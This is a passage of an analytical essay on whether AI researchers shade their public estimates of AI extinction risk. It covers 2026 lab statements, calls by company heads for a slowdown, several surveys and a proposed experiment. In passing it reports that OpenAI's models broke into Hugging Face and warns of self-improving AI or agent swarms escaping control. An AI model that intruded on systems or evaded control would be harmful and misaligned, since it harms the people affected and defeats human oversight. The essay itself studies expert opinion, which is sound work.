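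A more modest version of the argument is still plausible. The leading companies may want rules they helped write, strict enough to satisfy the public but mild enough for the companies to accept. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, says experts criticised a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill for weakening what the states had done. Warning about extinction could help a company get invited to draft such a law. Wanting mild rules would also explain why a company can express alarm in an interview and fight an audit bill a month later.

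### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest public statement by lab employees appeared on 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Because competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to back an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing everyone at once.

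The AI workers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they don't want a pause.

An early version of *Pacing the Frontier* listed 1,171 employees, and a later version lists 1,386, about 18% more. The early names included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and his counterparts Jared Kaplan at Anthropic, Shengjia Zhao at Meta and John Schulman at Thinking Machines, a newer company. Amodei also signed. The later version includes Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own company.

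Schulman said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two researchers at rival labs may both want the option of slowing down while each believes the other wants to race. A private survey would show them they were wrong, but neither could be sure the other had read it. If both sign a public statement, each can see the other's name and knows that the other can see theirs.

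About 85% of the later total had signed by the time of the early version. This seems to fit Kuran's account of revolutions, which suggests that people will sign in a rush once signing looks safe. But the organisers presumably gathered many of those names before publishing, as is usual for open letters, so a thousand names appearing at once needn't mean that a thousand people changed their behaviour in a week.

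Some of these signatures agreed with the employer's position. An Anthropic engineer who signed was joining her chief executive and four of the company's co-founders. She was also repeating company policy, since Anthropic had said in June that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" (Philstar, 2026). Not signing might have been more awkward, because colleagues could look for her name. If she believed the risk was negligible and signed to please her manager, she was conforming by expressing alarm she didn't feel. Signing may have taken more courage at Meta, given what Zuckerberg had said over the years, though Zhao's name offered some protection there too.

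The statement is also very weak evidence of what any signatory believes. It contains no probability and doesn't mention extinction, so someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% could both sign it sincerely. The personal comments beneath it are more informative because signatories chose to go further in them. In a comment that no superior had given him to sign, Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive" we must coordinate to slow down. But Altman was saying similar if milder things at the time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him telling a podcast after the Hugging Face breach that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

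The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that critics read every safety letter from the big labs as an attempt to keep competitors out, but it calls this "a charge, not a proven motive".

### The calls of 12 September 2026

The heads of the labs went further in September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. At 10 a.m. in New York, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that the industry must improve its models more slowly. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30, and Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the essay pointed in the right direction (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

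Amodei warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, whatever its rivals did. Altman then promised access too (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

Companies don't usually advertise a product by promising to improve it more slowly. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell in the days after the calls for restraint, and thinks the market gives both companies a strong incentive not to slow down. Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Postponing a share sale is better evidence of worry than a post on X, since it delays a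 great deal of money. The calls were also unwelcome in Washington. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

The companies had a good reason to speak even if they weren't worried. Members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that otherwise everyone would know their statements were a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop".

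His test is too harsh. A company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to go first, because its rivals would overtake it and the risk might not fall. Actions short of a full slowdown are more useful evidence, and they are mixed. Less than three weeks after Altman promised to let evaluators in, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute that involved their dealings with METR, one such evaluator. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale in November. The alarm didn't deter its investors, who valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

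The calls also changed what we can infer from an employee's alarm. A researcher at one of these labs who demanded a slowdown in 2024, when her employer was fighting SB 1047, was probably annoying her managers, but if she made the same demand on 13 September 2026, she was agreeing with her chief executive.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. The statement had over 1,000 signatures within a week.

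Constantin (2026) points out in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories rarely agree about AI. Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, who fear extinction, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also signed. They could all sign because the statement takes no position on how large the risk is. Soares could sign even if he thinks Anthropic's warnings are too mild, and Verdon even if he thinks they are overblown.

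Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, says Anthropic's executives publicly warn of uncontrollable systems but privately boast to prospective investors that self-improvement is their "competitive advantage". The institute adds that Anthropic offered an algorithm for "AI self-teaching" in a leaked 2023 investor presentation, and that by 2026 the company said Claude was writing over 90% of its own code. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its promises to pause unsafe development.

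This is good evidence that Anthropic tells investors about the power of its technology as well as the danger, but not that anyone there overstates the danger. A system that improves itself could be both very profitable and very hard to control, and Anthropic made both claims in the same public prospectus. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) criticizes a disconnect between the company's branding and what it is building. That disconnect doesn't show that anyone at the company disbelieves its warnings. An executive who believes the risk is 10% might race anyway because he trusts his rivals even less, or because he wants the money.

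The accusation does bear on Anthropic's staff. If safety branding helps the company recruit, as the signatories say, an employee who posts a high estimate of the danger is helping her employer whether she means to or not. She may never notice any pressure, because her views already suit the company. She would find out whether there was any only if she changed her mind and told a reporter during the share sale that the danger was 0.1% and the safety work mostly unnecessary.

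How an employer would have viewed a researcher who put the risk at 10% depends on the company and the year. Facebook's chief executive thought such fears hysterical in 2016. OpenAI's said in late 2023 that we weren't all going to go extinct, and Anthropic's was asking the whole industry to slow down in September 2026. The subject matters too, as the complaints from OpenAI's economists suggest. A listener who knows only that a researcher works for a frontier lab therefore can't tell whether to adjust the researcher's estimate up or down.

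## What anonymous and public answers show side by side

Researchers' protected answers, which no audience can punish, should be higher than their public ones if most researchers play the risk down in public, and lower if most exaggerate it. Ideally, the same people would give both answers. The closest comparison, from 2021, is between the protected answers of one group of safety researchers and numbers that other people had published.

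### Bensinger's survey of safety researchers

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Most were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university institutes or the funder Open Philanthropy, and some had recently left OpenAI. Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been, the first because of too little technical safety research and the second because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. The 44 people who answered gave a median of 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, with means of about 30% and 40%. Answers varied widely, with one respondent giving about 2% to both questions and another more than 95%.

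Someone who kept a database of risk estimates compared the results of Bensinger's survey with earlier estimates. The survey ranked roughly fourth highest out of about 15 estimates, most of them published by named people. Rohin Shah, Ben Garfinkel and Paul Christiano had published lower figures, while Buck Shlegeris and Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to safety research, had published higher ones.

If safety researchers understated the risk in public, that would produce this ranking, but so could luck. A number placed at random in a list of 15 lands among the top four or the bottom four more often than not. The database's maintainer was still surprised, because this number was the average of 44 people's estimates rather than one person's. Many of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organisations, so the average should have fallen near the middle.

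Part of the difference comes from the questions. Bensinger set no deadline and counted any drastic loss of value. Several of the public estimates covered something narrower, such as the risk before 2070, the risk over the next hundred years, or the risk from AI systems that actively work against people. A researcher whose beliefs stayed the same would give Bensinger a higher number than she gave for any of those narrower risks, even if she was frank every time.

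Bensinger also noticed that people with high estimates wrote far more in the comment boxes, but he didn't know why. They may have been waiting for a chance to explain themselves safely, or they may have felt that an estimate as high as 80% needed an explanation.

### The surveys that came out lower

Three earlier surveys, whose organisers removed names before publishing, all produced lower figures than Bensinger's. This is the main evidence that publicity doesn't hold estimates down. One survey was taken at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and another was an AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers. The third, from 2020, covered 75 people who worked on existential risk or AI safety and governance. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%.

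One participant in the discussion thought that only the 2020 survey counted against Bensinger's, because the conference was too long ago and machine-learning researchers reason about the subject quite differently from people in effective altruism. That seems right, but it leaves only two surveys to compare, and they differed in almost everything that might matter.

| | Bensinger (2021), second question | Survey of 75 (2020) |
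|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 44 | 75 |
| Median | 30% | 10% |
| Mean | about 40% | 23% |
| MIRI staff among those who named an employer | 5 of 27 | 1 of 43 |
| Form of answer | any probability | choice from a list |
| Deliberate misuse of AI | left out | included |

MIRI's staff are much more pessimistic than most safety researchers, and the five who identified themselves to Bensinger gave a mean of 80% on the second question. Excluding them leaves 39 respondents and lowers the mean from about 40% to about 35%, which closes only five points of the 17-point gap between the two surveys. Some of the 17 people who named no employer may also have worked at MIRI. Excluding all 17 as well lowers the mean to 28% and the median to 26%. The mean is then close to that of the 2020 survey, but the median is still more than twice as high.

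The 17 people who left the employer box blank averaged 45%, against 28% for people who named an employer other than MIRI. If they left it blank to avoid attaching a high number to their institution, they expected that attaching it would do some harm. Unidentified MIRI staff could also explain the difference, but it would take five or six of them. That would mean ten or eleven of the 17 people Bensinger contacted at MIRI replied, compared with about a third of everyone else, which is possible since a colleague was asking. People who had just left OpenAI may also have had no employer to name. Even if caution is the right explanation, these pessimists hid where they worked but still gave their estimates.

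The 2020 respondents picked their answers from a list that ran from 0.0001% to 100%, with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%. Bensinger argued that so many small numbers make a low answer look normal, and on his screen a respondent had to scroll down three pages to reach 65%. Someone firmly convinced of 30% could still choose it, but many of Bensinger's own respondents said that their probabilities were uncertain or unstable, and a list sways such people more easily. Nobody randomly assigned researchers to a list or a blank box, so we don't know how large the effect was.

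The wording also makes the comparison harder. Because the 2020 question included misuse, it should have drawn higher answers than Bensinger's second question. The organiser who reported the 2020 results suspected that "existential catastrophe" sounds less likely than the future being "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, although the two phrases were meant to mean nearly the same thing. Some respondents may also have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction, despite a note explaining that the term was broader.

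Comments from Bensinger's respondents show how much a person's sincere answer can depend on how they interpret a question's wording. One gave 50% on the second question but added that on the most plausible narrow reading the answer was more like 15%. Another gave 56% and said his answer would be 38% if he took the words literally. The first shift is larger than the difference between the two surveys' medians, even though the audience was the same.

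Finally, Bensinger was himself an audience for at least some of the answers. Readers of his results couldn't see who had given which answer, but he wrote that he had redacted respondents' names from the spreadsheet before publishing it, so those answers were confidential, not anonymous. His pessimism was well known, so pressure from him would have pushed the numbers up, and a survey meant to reveal negative gaps may have created some positive ones.

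He didn't simply get the answers he wanted, though. Shortly before the survey, he had publicly repeated an old prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would assign a probability above 10% to something close to his first question. Of the 19 respondents he could check against that prediction, only 11 (58%) gave a probability that high.

The participant who dismissed the two older surveys suggested that people with less expertise tend to defer to what they take to be the expert consensus. If experts had been cautious in public, others could sincerely adopt their cautious numbers and repeat them on an anonymous form, and a promise of secrecy would not correct for this. The 2020 survey went to a broader group than Bensinger's, so deference could explain its lower median. A simpler possible explanation is that the broader group had thought about the subject and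 was less worried.

The 2021 evidence slightly supports the idea that safety researchers understated the risk in public. It is consistent with a few of them understating it by a few points, or with none of them doing so.

### AI Impacts and the 5% median

Safety researchers are a small part of the field. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI research venues, including NeurIPS and ICML, and 2,778 answered. The median respondent put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from AI at 5%.

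This survey shows a framing effect more cleanly than anything in the 2021 comparison. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each respondent was randomly given one of three versions of the extinction question. The first asked about future AI advances causing extinction or something similar, the second added "within the next 100 years", and the third asked only about human inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 5% for the first two versions and 10% for the third.

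These answers are inconsistent as a set of beliefs, because extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI and so can't be more likely. Respondents were randomly assigned a version of the question, so selection is a poor explanation, and they were all answering the same surveyor. Mentioning loss of control probably brought a particular story to mind and made it feel more likely. The doubling exaggerates the difference, because people favour round numbers and a slight shift in opinion can move a median from 5% straight to 10%. But AI Impacts had seen the same pattern in 2022.

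Other wordings have given lower figures. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) mentions that Zhang and colleagues got a median of 2% with a similar question. In 2023, Karger and colleagues gave one group of respondents examples of rare events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower.

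This again raises the suspicion that "5%" is just a polite way of saying "can't rule it out". AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the chance is one in a million, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1. It also points out that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't. If 5% were a mistake that people correct when they think more, their numbers should have been lower. These are good replies, but neither explains why mentioning lightning changed people's answers so much.

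Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median probability of 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Over those years, extinction went from a subject that could embarrass a machine-learning researcher to one that Hinton and Bengio discussed with reporters. If stigma had been lowering the anonymous answers, we would expect the median to rise as the stigma faded. The median stayed the same, which suggests that stigma had little effect on what researchers told AI Impacts, though it could still have affected what they told their colleagues.

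AI Impacts has since released results from its 2024 survey. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". They answered well before the resignations and the calls for a slowdown in 2026.

### The people who did not answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of the questions came from the perspective of people who fear extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objected to the wording of the extinction question. Refusals like Dietterich's are a problem for the survey because they aren't random. If sceptics decline and worried researchers respond, the median risk estimate will be too high even if every answer is honest.

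The series has had this problem from the start. Nearly four times as many researchers ignored the 2016 survey as answered it, and Grace (2017) wrote in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that "we don't know" what those people thought. Her team had tried to keep researchers' opinions from affecting whether they responded by offering money and saying only that it wanted to ask about progress in the field.

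AI Impacts used much the same approach in 2023. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and respondents received $50. About 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so very few could have quit when extinction came up. Of those who looked at the questions, 15% left without answering any, but many of them had probably gone before the third page, where extinction first appeared.

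AI Impacts knows of a few people who refused to take its survey because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up about 10% of those who didn't respond, although AI Impacts doubts the share is that high. In 2024 it asked people who declined the survey for their reasons. Twelve replied, and two said they wanted to avoid helping causes they disliked, such as campaigns to slow AI down.

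Suppose 10% of the 17,000 people who didn't answer in 2023, or about 1,700, were refusing on principle, and all of them would have given a lower number than anyone who took part. Suppose also that the other 18,300 people on the mailing list think like the respondents. The median answer among all 20,000 would then be at about the 45th percentile of those who answered, and according to AI Impacts the answer there was also 5%. So refusals like Dietterich's probably don't account for the result.

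The larger uncertainty is about the roughly 15,500 people who ignored the invitation for no known reason. In a check by AI Impacts, respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. Few of them can have taken the survey out of a passion for AI safety, so high turnout among enthusiasts doesn't explain the 5%. It is weaker evidence about whether scornful people stayed away. There is also a known bias toward lower estimates, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave higher estimates but replied less often.

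Dietterich's refusal is itself a public statement, because he put his name to his objection. A less secure researcher with the same objection might have deleted the email without replying.

### The 3% who named existential risk

A survey from University College London (UCL) appears to contradict AI Impacts. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in June and July 2024. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories. Only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

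O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets. They also criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as experts who can predict the future, and for demanding a probability, which they think hides the diversity of opinion. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* adds that the UCL answers were valuable for what they revealed about current perceptions of risk, not as predictions.

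But the UCL survey's 3% is the share of people who named extinction as their greatest worry, while the AI Impacts survey's 5% is a probability of extinction. The same researchers could produce both results without hiding anything. If a hundred researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%, three might still name it as their greatest worry. The other 97 might name misinformation, lost jobs or something else, because they see misinformation online every day and think extinction is unlikely.

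AI Impacts' respondents also worried about ordinary harms. More than half thought AI spreading misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, and at least a third said the same about each of the eleven scenarios AI Impacts listed.

The 3% also depends on how the UCL team drew its categories. Another 4.0% of replies went under "alignment and control", 2.0% under "advanced AI" and 1.0% under "disempowerment", which AI Impacts' question would have counted along with extinction. Together the four come to about 10%, or slightly less because a reply could go into more than one category. That is still a small minority, but bias (4.5%) and privacy (4.0%) also had small shares. Respondents made only one choice and their replies were sorted into 51 categories, so a small share doesn't show that researchers don't care about a worry.

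The two teams also disagree about response rates. AI Impacts puts its own at 15% and UCL's at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues, the UCL team, report 7.6%. Both UCL figures can be correct. Of the 99,516 people the team wrote to, 7.6% (7,595) started the survey, and 4.3% (4,260) gave the answers it analysed. AI Impacts' 15% includes everyone who entered any answer, so it is fairer to compare it with the 7.6%, which makes its response rate about twice UCL's. UCL offered no payment, and its team assumes that the people who answered were not perfectly representative.

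In UCL's survey, researchers in companies were more likely than those in universities to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. This hints that companies aren't mainly silencing worried staff, because we might expect such staff to sound more worried than academics when they answer anonymously. But UCL's "firms" include every sort of company that employs AI researchers, and very few of the respondents can have worked at a frontier lab. People who worry about AI may also avoid jobs in industry.

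Neither survey can measure the gap between what researchers say anonymously and what they say in public. AI Impacts has thousands of estimates, but it doesn't know what the same people say at conferences. A respondent who entered 5% might tell her department 1% and a safety workshop 15%. UCL didn't ask for a probability, so it has no number to compare with public estimates. AI Impacts respondents had also received a personal email and were expecting $50, so a cautious one could reasonably have assumed that the surveyor knew who she was.

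### When public numbers are the higher ones

In 2021 the anonymous answers seemed high next to the public record, but recent public estimates are higher than AI Impacts' median. Yoshua Bengio's figure in 2023 was 20%. Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) cites about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI. He also cites a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

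Selection is a better explanation than exaggeration for the gap between these figures and the 5% median. Few people with an estimate of 1% announce it, and few reporters would interview them if they did. If we ignored selection, the comparison would suggest that researchers greatly exaggerate in public, but the same comparison for safety researchers in 2021 suggested that they understated the risk.

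*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large an effect selection can have. People who attended an event at Harvard University answered a version of AI Impacts' general extinction question. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers, and their median was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5%. The Harvard question included the word "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank box, and was asked more than two years later. Even so, much of the difference must come from who attended. Pressure would be the most likely explanation for a difference between named and anonymous researchers only if the difference were very large or the two groups were very similar.

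The public record is missing many worried researchers as well as sceptics. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The 10% that Evan Hubinger posted in September 2026 was a stronger claim than most of theirs because it covered a single decade. But a large minority of the field had already given an alarming number in the survey, and hardly any of them had said it publicly. They may have been afraid to, or nobody may have asked them.

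### Slowing down or stopping

In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (7 November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This policy preference is a poor guide to anyone's estimate of extinction risk. A researcher who puts that risk at 1% may want a slowdown because of cyberattacks or unemployment, while another who puts it at 40% may oppose one because she expects less careful developers to take the lead.

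Counting "slow down" and "stop" answers together also groups people who disagree, since many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* didn't want a pause. After the September calls for restraint, a lab researcher could choose "slow down" without defying her employer, but she might have been more hesitant to choose "stop".

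## How to find out which audience is responsible

Suppose we somehow learn that a researcher who says 5.5% in public believes the risk is 10%. In the simple model, her gap of −4.5 points is k times the distance from her belief to her audience's norm. Reviewers whose norm is 1% would produce that gap if k were 0.5 (0.5 × −9), and an employer whose norm is 5% would produce it if k were 0.9 (0.9 × −5). We see only the product of k and the distance, so we can't tell whether she was thinking of her reviewers or her employer.

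A lab researcher on a podcast may have reviewers, funders and the press office in mind at once. Each audience has its own norm and its own degree of influence on her, which makes six unknowns, and nobody can work those out from one answer. To separate the audiences' effects, someone has to change who is listening while her belief stays the same.

It would be easier to ask people whom they fear. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll by Movchan, a marketing agency, in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned losing equity. At face value, the wider industry and the employer matter about equally. But the poll doesn't separate people who kept quiet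 about a chatbot's arithmetic from people who kept quiet about extinction. People may also misjudge their own motives, like the researcher who noticed only afterwards that he had been shading his numbers.

### When opposite gaps cancel

If 50 of 100 researchers understate the risk by 5 points in public and the other 50 overstate it by 5 points, the average gap between their public and anonymous answers is zero. A surveyor who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that none of them bend their public statements.

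Looking at the spread of answers sometimes helps. If all 100 researchers believe 15% but their public answers split into 10% and 20%, the surveyor will notice. But suppose 50 of them work at safety nonprofits, believe 10% and say 15%, while the other 50 work in university departments, believe 15% and say 10%. Then half the answers are 10% and half are 15%, both in public and in private. To detect the difference, the surveyor would have to compare each person's public and private answers, or at least look at the nonprofits and the departments separately.

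The same problem may arise within the safety community, because it isn't a single audience. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which reported the 59 leaders' answers, listed at least five clusters of people who say they care about existential risk. They included people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academics in machine learning, and people around Anthropic, who the commenter thought were more favourable to racing. A researcher who believes the risk is 40% might give a higher figure to MIRI's staff and a lower one to a group whose median estimate is 25%. A study that put both groups under "safety community" could miss both changes.

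Braghieri shows with a formal model that uneven pressure is also worse for listeners than uniform pressure. If every speaker adds 5 percentage points, a listener who knows this can subtract 5. If half add 5 and half subtract 5, someone who says 15% may believe 10% or 20%, and a listener who knows the average gap still can't tell which.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the researcher still believes the risk is 10% while her circumstances change. Reviewers think 1% is sensible, safety funders think 30% is, and her employer prefers a figure either lower or higher than her own. The table shows how we should expect what she says to change.

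| Source of the pressure | Different venues in one month | She leaves a frontier lab | She gets tenure | Her safety grant ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream machine learning | Lower at the conference | Little change; a fall if she joins a university | A rise, if she feared hiring committees | No change |
| Safety community | Higher at the safety workshop | No change if she keeps the same friends and funders | No change | A fall, unless she wants another grant |
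| Employer that wants calm | Low in every public venue | A rise | Does not apply to lab staff | No change |
| Employer that gains from alarm | High in every public venue | A fall | Does not apply to lab staff | No change |
| Nobody | No change | No change | No change | No change |

A researcher's managers can watch a recording of a talk wherever she gives it, so their influence won't necessarily make her statements differ between a conference and a workshop. If they do influence her, her statements should change when she leaves the company. But reviewers remain her audience after she changes jobs, for as long as she submits papers.

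The predictions depend on what she believes. If she believed 40%, she would be above both the funders' norm and the reviewers', and both audiences would push her to state a lower number. Any test therefore needs an estimate of her belief as well as a record of what she says.

Evidence from psychology suggests that tenure may be a weaker test than it looks. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues interviewed 41 scholars to find out which conclusions their field treats as taboo. They picked ten, such as the claim that men and women differ psychologically because of evolution. They then invited 4,603 professors at 133 American universities to an anonymous survey, and 470 answered at least some of it. Professors rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that each conclusion was true and how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs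 about it in a professional setting, such as a conference.

Tenured professors averaged 40.0 for reluctance and untenured ones 40.6. The two groups also feared every listed consequence about equally, including being fired. Clark and colleagues suggest that this is because tenure doesn't protect professors from what they fear most. Fear of attacks on social media scored 64 and fear of ostracism by peers 55, while fear of losing the job scored only 18. So if an AI researcher's public estimate of risk stays the same after she gets tenure, that is some evidence against pressure from the hiring committee, but she may still be influenced by fear of ridicule from colleagues.

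But the survey compared different people at one time and did not vary the audience. If outspoken psychologists are less likely to get tenure, the tenured group will seem timid even if tenure itself makes people bolder. The professors also described their own reluctance, which may not match what they say at conferences.

In the survey of professors, those who thought a claim was true were more reluctant to speak about it for nine of the ten conclusions. The exception was the claim that academia discriminates against Black people, where those who thought it was false were more reluctant. A survey of AI researchers could likewise ask how reluctant they would be to say that extinction risk is above 30%, that it is below 0.1%, or that their employer's safety testing is inadequate. A researcher who is reluctant only to criticize the testing is probably worried about how her employer would react.

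### Telling respondents who will see their answers

Braghieri's experiment with California students is a good model for varying the audience directly. He told every participant that about 200 other students would see results from the survey. Half read that these students would see only combined results and that nobody, including the research team, would link answers to names. The other half read that the students would see individual answers, and that participants didn't need to type in their names because the university's system already had them. At the second of the two campuses, their screens then displayed their first and last names. Everyone rated their agreement, from 0 to 10, with ten statements on sensitive subjects such as reparations for slavery and five on less sensitive ones such as import tariffs.

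The first wave, in 2019, had 320 students. Those who expected exposure gave answers 0.24 standard deviations, or about half a point on the scale, closer to what their campus considered acceptable. They did not differ significantly from the other students on the dull statements. The published version adds two larger waves, bringing the total to 1,699 students, and Braghieri's pooled effect is only about 0.13 standard deviations. The 59 safety leaders' estimates had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so a shift of 0.13 standard deviations among them would be about 3 percentage points.

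The average shift hides differences between groups of students. In the first wave, moderates and conservatives shifted significantly more than liberals, and the difference between the two groups' views was one and a half times as large in private as in public. When Braghieri paid other students to predict the results, most failed to identify political ideology as the factor that mattered, and many expected white or male students to shift more. Orlando reports that students asked to work out private answers from public ones tended to take the public answers as authentic if nobody had mentioned social pressure. People who feel sure they know which AI researchers shade their public risk estimates may be no better at guessing.

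Braghieri could also detect misreporting when some students exaggerated their support and others hid it, which may leave the average unchanged but makes their answers worse at predicting their behavior. Before assigning students to a group, he asked how much of a possible $100 prize they would give to a charity. In the third wave, the charity campaigned for transgender women to take part in women's sports. He then used each student's answer about transgender athletes to predict whether she had offered any money. Given one donor and one non-donor, the private answers put the pair in the right order 83% of the time, and the public answers 73%. A study of AI researchers could use a charity that campaigns to slow AI development, although a donation would reflect their policy views as well as their risk estimates.

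A version for AI researchers could have four steps:

1. A month beforehand, the surveyor collects each person's confidential estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and her guess at what each audience would consider sensible.
2. The surveyor randomly assigns her an audience: 200 reviewers for a large machine-learning conference, 200 safety researchers and funders, or senior managers at her own employer.
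3. Within each of these groups, half the participants learn that the audience will see only averages, and half learn that it will see their answers with their names.
4. Everyone estimates the risk again and answers a few dull questions for comparison.

The named and unnamed halves both hear about the same safety funders, so the difference between their answers should mostly reflect exposure, even if mentioning those funders brings frightening scenarios to mind (a framing effect). Suppose participants who believe 11% tell reviewers 11% when unnamed and 8% when named, and they think the reviewers' norm is 1%. The shift is −3 points and the distance to the norm is −10, so k, the shift divided by the distance, is 0.3. The surveyor can calculate k separately for funders and managers, which isn't possible with a single gap.

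If researchers who put the risk above the reviewers' norm gave equally high estimates with and without their names, that would weaken the claim that mainstream machine learning bends public statements. The same claim about the safety community would be weaker if people below the funders' norm didn't raise their estimates when named. Employers might push estimates down or up, and both claims would be weaker if naming people to their managers didn't change their answers in either direction or make more of them drop out.

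Dropouts matter because critics accuse employers of causing silence. About 12% of Braghieri's first-wave students left after he had assigned them to groups, in similar proportions from both groups. A lab employee who learns that her managers will read her answer may quit the survey. The surveyor should report such exits as a finding, since leaving those people out of the analysis would hide their silence.

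Finding no difference between audiences wouldn't prove that everyone was sincere. Respondents might assume that anything they told 200 reviewers would soon reach their managers, so changing the audience would make no difference to them. Someone who said 10% a month earlier may also repeat it to seem consistent.

The person running a survey is also an audience, as Rob Bensinger was for his 2021 survey. To measure how much this affects the answers, a known pessimist about AI risk could sign a random half of the invitations and a known sceptic could sign the rest.

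The biggest practical problem is recruiting enough people. By the usual rule of thumb, a study needs about 930 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.13 standard deviations, which is Braghieri's pooled effect. Testing three audiences, with a named and an unnamed group for each, would require about 5,600 people, twice as many as answered the AI Impacts survey in 2023. If the study also used participants' earlier confidential answers, and these had a correlation of 0.8 with the later ones, about 330 people per group would be enough. Without the earlier answers, a study with 100 people from a frontier lab in each group could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, three times Braghieri's effect.

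This experiment is also hard to run honestly. Braghieri's warning was literally true, but he removed the names before passing on any answers. Misleading well-known researchers about who will read their views on extinction would make them less likely to trust the next survey. If the surveyor actually sends the named answers, participants must agree beforehand to whichever audience they are assigned, and the people most afraid of their employers will probably refuse.

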